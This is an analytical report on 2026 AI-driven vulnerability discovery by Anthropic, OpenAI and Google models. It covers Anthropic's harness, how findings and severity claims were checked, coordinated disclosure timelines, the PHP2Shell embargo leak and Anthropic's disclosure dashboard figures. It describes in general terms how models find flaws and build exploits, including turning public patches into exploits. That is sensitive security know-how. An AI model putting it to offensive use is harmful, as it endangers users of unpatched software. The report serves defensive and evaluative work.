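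Eli Schwartz, writing from a Gentoo Linux project address, replied the same day. He quoted an OpenSC developer who had called the function involved "a magnet" for static analysis tools and CVEs and said it should be removed (Schwartz, 2026). Schwartz concluded that the developers thought the change pointless and made it only to stop the reports.

That is a plausible reading of the remark, but a developer tired of reports about a function could still have a real bug in the code that uses it. Neither Malcolm nor Schwartz tested whether an attacker could trigger the flaw. The missing CVE records are also weak evidence, since many real fixes never get one. The missing releases matter more to users, because a fix in the development code does not protect people who install official versions. The exchange did not disprove the 500, but it showed that three examples are little evidence for the rest.

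### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

The April report on Mythos Preview gave far more detail. Anthropic used the same simple harness as before. Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy of the model a different file so that many copies wouldn't find the same bug. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. Another copy then filtered the bug reports, and hired security professionals checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to developers.

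When a program's source code was not public, the model first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, then searched it for flaws and checked any candidates against the original program. Anthropic says the model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. None had been patched as of April, so Anthropic gave no details.

Carlini and colleagues described three open-source flaws that had been patched:

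- A 27-year-old error in how OpenBSD handles network connections. An attacker could repeatedly crash any machine that accepted a connection. OpenBSD has a reputation for security, and people often use it for firewalls.
- The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw, an out-of-bounds write in the code that decodes a common video format. It could crash the program. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement, the company said that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw.
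- The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, a buffer overflow in the system's file-sharing service. An attacker anywhere on the internet could take complete control of the server without logging in.

The FreeBSD flaw is the most serious of the three and the best evidence of an unaided search. Mythos Preview found it and wrote a working exploit over several hours, with no human help after the initial request. According to Carlini and colleagues, an outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because several defences that normally stop such an attack did not apply to that part of the code.

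The model costs were modest. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against using that figure, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. These sums exclude the cost of the staff who set up the search and the professionals who checked the results.

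The report also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessors on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where the programs accept input, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced around 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest levels and one on the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 on the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and took full control of ten fully patched programs, which neither older model did. The benchmarks in the previous section show a similar pattern, with a much larger lead in exploits than in finding flaws.

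### How the reviewers rated the findings

Anthropic said the model had found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only 198 of its reports. The reviewers gave the same severity as the model in 89% of those reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

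That step is uncertain. Anthropic sent the findings that looked most severe to the reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. Anthropic also paid the reviewers, and the model's ratings may have influenced them if they saw those ratings before choosing their own. Later checks were less favourable. By late May, people had confirmed a high or critical rating for 62.4% of 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated at those levels. The model was usually right that a bug existed, but it overrated severity more often than the April figure suggested.

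### What outsiders could check in April

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when Anthropic published its report, and naming them would have helped attackers. Outsiders could read the fixes for the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws and a handful of others, and look up the FreeBSD flaw's CVE record. Those few cases showed that Mythos Preview could find old, serious flaws in heavily tested software, but they could not confirm that it had found thousands.

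For some of the undisclosed findings, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document or, in practice, write a different document that produces the same string. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April. Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's developers.

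A hash proves only that a file existed, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could have been empty. Anthropic listed hashes for just 15 documents, some of which were a report and an exploit for the same flaw. These hashes help rebut the suspicion that the company invented those findings afterwards, but they don't cover the thousands of other findings.

Even after every fix was public, readers would still lack some of the information needed to judge the results, because the company chose which software to search, how many attempts to make and which successes to describe. For example, Carlini and colleagues mention that coworkers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a working exploit by morning, but do not say how often such overnight attempts failed.

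### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on general sale, so that they could search their own software and the open-source software they depend on for vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. The named partners were four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

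In its May 22, 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It said that most partners had found hundreds each, and that several reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, one of the few partners for which the update gave a figure, had found 400 vulnerabilities in those two severity bands.

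Anthropic did not publish a list of the ten thousand findings. It cited the convention of waiting 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing details. The first month of results was well within that period. The reason is sound, but readers could not break down the total by product, type of flaw or severity. The update also gives no overall true positive rate for the partners' findings. The CVE catalogue may never supply the missing information, since it leaves out companies' internal systems.

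The total is still worth taking seriously, because a software maker has little to gain from announcing hundreds of serious flaws in its own products, and its engineers are well placed to judge them. But several partners sell security products and benefit from public alarm. The partners also had free credits and a reason to search hard during the tenfold increase, so it probably reflects more searching as well as a better model.

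The figure of ten thousand is separate from Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects, which produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities of all severities, according to the same update. Press accounts are mistaken when they add the two figures or treat either as a count of fixed vulnerabilities.

Anthropic said in May that it would work with the US and allied governments, among others, to bring in more partners. In October it moved existing members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a broader programme that any qualifying security professional can apply to join.

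### OpenAI's searches in 2026

In June, OpenAI published comparable results from its GPT-5.5-Cyber model and related systems. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, five exploitable ones in Chrome's JavaScript engine and, after about a week's work, more than ten in Safari. In OpenBSD, the company's models found a 23-year-old memory error that would give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. In Linux, they flagged hundreds of possible problems, and OpenAI had automatically produced exploits for 24 that let a local user gain greater privileges.

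OpenAI staff came across a Firefox flaw while evaluating GPT-5.5 for safety, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards working exploits. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the patch. If OpenAI is right, all five teams had been relying on the same flaw, so it was serious, but the model was not alone in finding it.

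Patch the Planet is a project in which the security company Trail of Bits uses OpenAI's models to help open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the company's engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects, submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 reports. The engineers checked every security finding by hand before sending it. OpenAI, which sells the models, acknowledges that they produce many false positives and that this check was essential, which is a reason to discount any total that includes unchecked findings.

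By November the numbers were much larger. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that found and validated 948 Linux vulnerabilities that let a local user gain greater privileges, and generated a patch for each. Model usage cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) adds that the model, GPT-6 Cyber, had reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities in all and built working exploits for these 948. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166 in the same harness.

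The rise from 166 to 948 is better evidence of progress than the rise from 24 in June, because the harness stayed the same. Each of the 948 has a working exploit, so the count does not depend on a model's own severity ratings. An attacker would still need some access to the machine first. A model-generated patch protects users only after the kernel's maintainers accept it and users install it.

### Google's searches in 2026

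Google's security firm Mandiant reported on a harness that it had used internally for ten months. During an investigation into stolen company code, the tool found over 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. Help Net Security called them critical in its headline, *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, but Mandiant's figure is for high-severity flaws. The search was urgent because whoever stole the code could look for the same flaws. Over the ten months, the tool produced tens of thousands of findings and 12 CVE records, with another dozen flaws in the process of disclosure. Much of the difference may come from private code, but a count of findings can still be far larger than a count of public vulnerabilities.

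Google also released a series of models for this work. In July, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a model for finding, validating and patching flaws. Gemini 4 Argon followed in October, and Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Gemini 4 Carbon, released later that month, scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). GPT-5.5 had solved 58% in the benchmark's original tests.

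Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google first gave its strongest models to vetted defenders. This limits misuse, but it also keeps most independent researchers from repeating a developer's search while the results are new. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses within two weeks.

The security company Calif, working with OpenAI, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Another security company, Wiz, had discovered and reported the flaw independently, according to OpenAI's October 2026 post on *Patch the Planet*. Wiz's report is good evidence that the flaw was real and serious. It also meant that at least two groups could find the flaw before a fix existed, so OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several security companies spent two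 months preparing protections before the details became public.

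## How AI-found vulnerabilities are disclosed

Calif, Wiz and OpenAI kept quiet about the PHP flaws for two months because they were following coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's developers privately and publishes the details only after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. The practice developed among people who found flaws one at a time, but AI developers now find them by the hundred, and two groups may find the same flaw within weeks of each other.

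### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds the caption flaw in the photo viewer and reports it privately to the maintainers on March 1, with an explanation and a test photo that crashes the program.

The maintainers then acknowledge the report. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays for work on the language, advises them to reply quickly even if they have nothing to say yet, and to promise only a date they can keep. The foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) also warns that GitHub's private reporting tool has no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainers and the reporter have to agree separately on the embargo, the period during which everyone who knows about the vulnerability keeps it secret.

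Next, the maintainers reproduce the crash, add the missing length check and test it. They release a new version with an advisory, a short notice of which versions are affected and how serious the flaw is. The researcher publishes the technical details later.

Anthropic's convention is to wait 90 days after reporting a vulnerability before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. If the viewer's maintainers release their fix on April 1, Anthropic can publish around May 16. If they never release one, it can publish on May 30. If the fix comes on the ninetieth day, Anthropic can wait another 45 days, which accounts for the 135-day limit it set itself in April.

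Each delay protects some people at the expense of others. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects users from attackers who have not found it, but if other attackers already have, users don't know to stop opening photos from strangers. Waiting to publish the details after the fix protects people who update slowly, but others might have updated the same day if they had known how serious the flaw was. The deadline is meant to protect users of software whose developers would otherwise never fix the flaw. But when an overworked volunteer misses it, attackers get the details while users have no fix to install.

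AI weakens the case for the first of these delays. If one team can find a flaw with a widely available model, another team can too, and may not report it.

### Where the developers' policies differ

Disclosure policies differ most clearly in their time limits. Google's Project Zero, which did much to establish the 90-day limit, has since 2021 published details 30 days after a fix if the fix arrives within the 90 days. OpenAI's 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other people's software sets no deadline by default. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI was still asking maintainers and researchers in October 2026 how long the window should be. Open-ended timing is easier on volunteer maintainers, but it removes the main pressure on companies that would rather not spend money on a fix, and it gives users no date by which they can expect to hear about a flaw.

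Keeping a flaw secret does less good once attackers are exploiting it, so Project Zero shortens its disclosure deadline to seven days in such cases. OpenAI's October proposal for critical flaws gives no number of days, but Zorz lists four events that would prompt a review of the timetable: attackers exploit the flaw, someone leaks it, a public patch reveals it, or a stalled repair puts users at greater risk. Anthropic's May summary of its policy gives only the two ordinary periods, with no separate one for flaws under attack.

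Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had people check their models' work before it reaches maintainers. Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces each flaw, rates its severity again, checks whether a fix already exists and writes the report. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its researchers reviewed every patch from CodeMender before sending it to a project.

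Disclosure rules are harder to write for overloaded maintainers. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are short of time, and some have asked it to report more slowly. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard of open-source findings that it contacts maintainers according to the severity of a finding and the number of reports they already have. This is considerate, but users keep running the flawed code while a report waits. If the 90 days begin only when Anthropic sends the report, as its promise in April implied, no deadline covers the time a confirmed flaw spends in its queue. Project Zero's policy is more rigid and allows a grace period of at most 14 days, for a fix that is nearly ready. OpenAI's proposal gives maintainers the final decision on who hears about a critical flaw early.

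Credit matters to AI developers because being named in an advisory is public evidence that their model found a real vulnerability. Apple's advisories have credited Google's Big Sleep by name, as they would a human researcher. PHP's advisory credits researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI together, so readers can't tell from the credit who found what or how much of the work a model did.

### What the volume of findings has changed

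Anthropic's own staff could not check its findings, so by May it was using six outside security firms. Their checks protect maintainers, who were already receiving many poor AI-written reports, and provide a second opinion on severity. But a model can produce candidate vulnerabilities much faster than six firms can check them, and the firms may know less about a project than the people who wrote it.

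Some maintainers therefore asked Anthropic to send its findings unchecked, and by late May it had sent 1,129 reports this way. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which maintainers in the PHP community offered to validate AI-generated findings themselves while the Foundation's engineer concentrated on making each one reproducible. The maintainers then decided whether each finding was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a mistake, and handled any disclosure on their own schedule. This works well when maintainers have time and know the code, but otherwise it brings back the problem that the outside firms were meant to solve.

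The Foundation had created the engineer's post in May. It described Volker Dusch, who holds the post, as a paid intermediary between researchers and maintainers in urgent, high-risk cases (PHP Foundation, 2026). Few open-source projects can afford to pay someone for this work.

Finders also increasingly attach a proposed fix to their reports. In the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits submitted more proposed code changes than bug reports. A good fix saves the maintainer most of the work, but a bad one can hide the flaw without removing it.

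In October 2026 Anthropic went further with OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the service uses Mythos and other Claude models to find vulnerabilities and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. Gooding works for Socket, which sells tools for securing open-source code. Sending reports directly to maintainers shortens the time a flaw waits in someone else's queue. How much work the service saves will depend on how many of the reports are wrong.

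OpenAI has focused more on widening the group of people who search for flaws. Its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme lets vetted defenders use its models for security work that the models would otherwise refuse. SecurityWeek reported that a partner programme also lets security vendors build GPT-5.5, with this access, into their own products. Socket advertises that it is in the first cohort of a new version of the scheme, alongside Calif, Semgrep and Trail of Bits. More searchers will find more flaws before attackers do, but they will also duplicate many of each other's findings, and every vendor with access becomes another organisation that has to handle undisclosed flaws and contact maintainers.

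The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a guide for both sides on October 20, *Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities Using AI* (OpenSSF, 2026). OpenSSF describes it as a set of principles that should outlast any one tool. The guide covers the process from preparing the code to releasing and deploying a fix, including how to handle reports from outsiders.

Two of OpenSSF's recommendations bear directly on disclosure. The first is to separate finding vulnerabilities from validating them, because an AI agent that does both often dismisses real ones. This error is the opposite of the false alarms people usually worry about, and it makes a clean result from a single agent weak evidence that the code is safe. The second is to accept an AI-written patch only after automated tests and human review, because such patches often fix a symptom but leave the cause,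 break neighbouring features or introduce new weaknesses. OpenSSF also suggests adding a permanent test for each repaired flaw, to catch it if it is reintroduced.

### Proving later what a secret report contained

While a vulnerability report is secret, outsiders have only the finder's word that it exists. Anthropic published 15 hashes in April and has since expanded them into a public ledger so that outsiders can check later.

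For the photo viewer, Anthropic would write a document that lists the project's name, the class of bug, its location in the code, when the model found it and how to reproduce it. The document would also include any severity ratings so far from Claude and the outside firm, and a separate hash of the file that triggers the crash. A standard function called SHA-3-512 would then turn the document into a 128-character hash. A single extra space in the document would change this hash completely, so strict formatting rules fix the order of the entries and remove spaces between them.

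Anthropic reveals the rest in stages:

1. Before it contacts the maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and the date of the commitment.
2. Once it has sent the report, the ledger adds the finding's status, its severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the project and the class of bug, and publishes the document itself, so that anyone can check it against the hash.

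A match rules out one kind of cheating, in which a company waits for someone else to reveal a flaw and then claims its model found it months earlier. But the proof depends on the date being correct, and Anthropic runs the page that shows it. Someone outside the company therefore needs to have saved a copy of the ledger at the time.

The hash does not prove that the bug is real or as severe as claimed, because a document describing an imaginary or exaggerated flaw can be hashed in the same way. It also does not prove that a model found the bug, because the document's account of the discovery is Anthropic's own. To check these claims, people need the maintainers' fix or advisory, or they have to follow the instructions and see whether the program fails.

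A dishonest finder could also publish hashes for a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. To guard against this suspicion, Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger. It marks retracted findings as withdrawn, so outsiders can count them. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and date and cannot learn why it was withdrawn. Often the reason is that Anthropic edited the document, which changed its hash.

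The ratings inside the document cannot change. If an outside firm later assigns a lower rating, Anthropic shows it next to the sealed one, so readers can see how far off the first estimate was.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency updates for two memory errors, known together as PHP2Shell. Either could let an attacker who hadn't logged in run code on almost any server that used PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) gives both a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that about 70% of websites run on PHP and that the flaws had been in it for more than a decade.

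Calif found its flaw in August, during an audit of PHP's source code that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, which Google owns, found both flaws some weeks later using its own Atlas system, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Calif had used. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, saying that it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif sells that sort of expertise, so it too has an interest in who gets the credit.

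The PHP Foundation had already found one of the two flaws in 2024, but its developers could not agree on a fix and the work stalled. The Foundation described the delay as a structural failure (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Whittaker instead says the bugs found in 2024 seemed impossible to exploit. Both accounts could be true, since agreeing on a fix is less urgent when a bug looks harmless. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* credits the AI-assisted researchers with turning the old bug into working exploits in two weeks.

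For at least one of the flaws, then, the advance was in exploiting it rather than finding it, which fits the benchmark results. Maintainers of most old projects have a list of bugs that were once judged too difficult to exploit. Those judgements assumed human attackers and may no longer hold.

#### Two months of preparation

OpenAI says it led the coalition that responded, while PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and the release. Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections that could block attacks on servers that had not yet been updated. The group also notified the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign governments before the release.

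The vulnerabilities stayed secret for most of that time but leaked a day before the planned disclosure (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). One of the leaks came from a forum user who posted the news without knowing it was under embargo (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). CERT-EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites shut down before a patch was available.

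The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo by shipping the fixes early (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploitation justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not hold up and that the early release was wrong.

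Some evidence supporting Lorenc appeared later. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) adds that several security companies saw attempts before the release. This doesn't show that the reports Lorenc relied on were sound, and a single attempt doesn't amount to a wave of attacks. Even if he was right about the danger, shipping the fix early protected Chainguard's customers while letting attackers study it before everyone else was protected. A recipient who learns of attacks can instead ask the maintainers to release the fix to everybody sooner.

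The Amazon record shows that someone was trying to exploit the flaw before the public leak and before defenders had a patch. This also qualifies a claim repeated in CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026), that researchers identified the weakness before hackers could exploit it. The researchers did find it in August, probably well before any attacker.

Many of the people who needed the updates were not ready when the updates arrived. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to check that it was installed. Warning them in advance would have broken the embargo.

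Still, Whittaker wrote on October 30 that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted", though his headline warned that the trouble was not over. It is hard to say how much the two months of secrecy helped, because firewall rules, fast updates and owners switching off their websites all played a part, but the firewall rules, at least, needed the preparation that secrecy allowed.

PHP's maintainers handled the next problem differently. On October 23, before they had a fix, they warned the public of another way to run code on a server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it affected only applications with an unusual configuration, and that the maintainers advised turning off one feature until the next routine release. Early publication makes sense when users can protect themselves at once and few are at risk, but PHP2Shell put many users at risk and they could not protect themselves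 at once.

### OpenAI's proposal, and a flaw in Java

Zorz describes how OpenAI used the experience to design a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software. First, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws. Second, organisations that protect many others get early notice so that, for instance, a distributor can adapt the fix to an older version or a security vendor can write firewall rules. Third, governments learn of the flaw. Fourth, once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators. Fifth, the patch and guidance are released, and the responders keep helping while people install the patch.

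The maintainers would choose early recipients by how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each would get only what its job requires, such as signs of an attack to look for in network logs or, for a few, a working exploit. These limits are sensible, but every stage before the last adds people who could leak the details. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and asks how to weigh it against the benefits of wide early notice. It also asks whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to patch machines that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. That would help with abandoned servers, although a mistake could break many machines at once.

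The proposal may be used often. OpenAI said in October that it was working on several other significant vulnerabilities and expected such findings to increase sharply. In November, news broke of a large flaw in Java, a language that about 90% of the biggest US companies use. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) mentions the flaw as the latest in the run of AI discoveries but doesn't say who found it or how it was disclosed, so the case adds little to the lessons from PHP. The paper also lists outages that week at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, which press reports linked to hurried patching. If that link is right, allowing too little time for patching also does harm.

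### Can an embargo still keep a secret?

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the argument of Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, that embargoes in open-source software are becoming less effective. He says AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, so an attacker no longer needs the secret report. He wants projects to patch and release faster because the time between disclosure and exploitation is shrinking.

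Open-source projects often reveal vulnerabilities when they fix them, because their code is public and usually so is every change to it. A skilled reader who sees a new length check in a photo viewer can infer that the length used to go unchecked. Few attackers once had the patience to read every change in every project and build exploits from the useful ones, but an AI agent can do this cheaply and around the clock.

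ExploitBench provides some support for this argument. It gives models the developers' patch, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, so the best models can turn a known patch into an exploit, at least for one browser engine. But a real attacker must first find that patch among thousands of ordinary changes, often with no description, and there is less evidence that models can do this.

The PHP case offers mixed evidence on whether embargoes still work. The embargo lasted nearly two months even though many organisations knew about the flaw, which is hard to reconcile with the view that secrecy no longer works at all. As far as is known, it failed because a forum user did not know the rules and a company chose to ship early. Nobody has shown that an agent pieced the flaw together from clues, but an attacker who had succeeded in doing so with one would have had no reason to announce it. The attempt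 that Amazon recorded could have come from such an attacker, from an insider's leak or even from someone testing a defence.

If Wiz's account is right, it made its discovery with only the source code and capable models, without any clue from Calif. Discretion cannot prevent this kind of independent discovery, which is a reason to keep embargoes short regardless of how much risk clues pose.

The argument for keeping embargoes is that publishing a vulnerability before a fix is ready exposes users to attack. If Calif had published in August, attackers would have had a route into a large share of the world's websites, and defenders would have had no patch or firewall rules. Madhavapeddy's remedy does not solve this problem, because even a fast fix takes time to write and test, and an agent with the full details needs less time to exploit the flaw. OpenSSF's warning about AI-written patches is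 another reason to keep some testing.

His argument is much stronger once a fix is visible, because the public code then reveals the vulnerability and withholding the explanation mostly delays attackers who lack a good model. OpenAI partly accepts this in its proposal, where it treats a revealing patch as a reason to change the timetable and warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". The 45 days after a patch still do some good by slowing those less capable attackers, but users may not have that long to update.

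The most dangerous gap is between a public fix and a release that people can install. In February, OpenSC and Ghostscript both had public fixes that were not yet in a release. An attacker could have used an AI agent to read the fixes in the development code, while users with the latest release still had the flaw. Projects can close most of that gap by preparing the fix in private and publishing the code and the release together.

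## Anthropic's disclosure figures, from candidates to patches

Anthropic's ledger of hashes is part of a larger dashboard that tallies what has happened to the vulnerabilities Anthropic's models found in open-source software. The dashboard is the fullest public record of its kind. Anthropic last updated it on November 2, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted those totals on November 30. The figures cover Anthropic's own searches and leave out what its Project Glasswing partners found in their own products.

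| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
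| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November column comes from Anthropic's current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and most of the May column comes from the dashboard's first version (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures count only what Mythos Preview found, while the November figures also count what other Claude models found.

Anthropic writes that it has "disclosed" 5,087 vulnerabilities. "Disclosed" here means reported to the maintainers, not made public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to the oss-security mailing list.

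An outside security firm checks some findings before maintainers receive them. Most reports in the November total went to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for every finding.

### How many candidates are real

By November the outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. The share had risen from 8% in May to 19% in late August, then fell because the models added 11,813 candidates between August 26 and November 2 while the firms reviewed only 1,368. At that pace, the firms would need more than four years to review the candidates already waiting. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

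The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. That is a high rate for AI-written bug reports, but the confirmed bugs include duplicates, bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. Anthropic says that it relies on the firms for this count because maintainers give their opinion only after they receive a report, and that the firms may sometimes be wrong. The count of 6,009 is therefore higher than the number of new vulnerabilities that maintainers agree need fixing.

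The reviewed candidates are not a random sample either. As of May, the model had rated 27% of its candidates high or critical, but these made up about 92% of those people had reviewed. The true positive rate is therefore weak evidence about medium- and low-severity candidates, which were most of the total. Nothing on the dashboard justifies multiplying all 37,966 candidates by the 94.2% rate to get almost 36,000 real vulnerabilities.

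The rising rate also does not show that the models improved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates by August 26 and confirmed 4,576 (91.4%). The number reviewed then grew by 1,368, but the number confirmed grew by 1,433, so at least 65 of the added confirmations did not come from new reviews. Either the firms changed their minds about some earlier findings or Anthropic changed which ones it counts. Anthropic does not explain the difference in its notes on changes between updates.

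### Confirmed findings that maintainers have not received

Only 1,862 findings, or 31% of the confirmed total, had gone to maintainers after review. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Some of the other 4,147 must be duplicates or known bugs that Anthropic will never send. Outsiders cannot tell how many are still waiting, since the ledger lists just 193 entries as not yet reported.

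Other people may find and fix the same bugs before Anthropic reports them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 findings that developers had already patched by then. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities and exploits. His count is small, but it may be incomplete because only a minority of the ledger's entries had enough detail for him to check.

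Anthropic now reports that different searchers are finding the same bugs more often. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it announced that it will cut the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others, for vulnerabilities it reports from January 1, 2027. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Anthropic will keep a separate seven-day window for flaws under active attack. As before, no deadline applies until Anthropic sends its report.

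The 3,225 direct reports make up 63% of the 5,087 total. The firms never checked them, so the 94.2% rate does not apply to them. Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives, although it calls all 5,087 reports vulnerabilities in its headline sentence.

Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports by November, down from 91% in May. An acknowledgement means only that somebody replied, possibly to say that the finding was not a vulnerability.

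### The November correction

The totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements were lower in November than in the October 2 update. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic explained that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. It marked these in the ledger and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn. The ledger's 7,349 entries now include 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals.

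Anthropic does not say how far the totals fell, but other figures give an idea. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. Adding the 1,654 duplicates to November's 3,225 direct reports gives 4,879. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that most of the duplicates went directly to maintainers, without a firm checking them first. If so, maintainers received the same bugs more than once and had to identify the duplicates themselves.

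Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and as withdrawn when the bug was already known elsewhere. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, misreads the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic waits. Even the 419 withdrawals are not all rediscoveries, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding or edits the document behind the hash.

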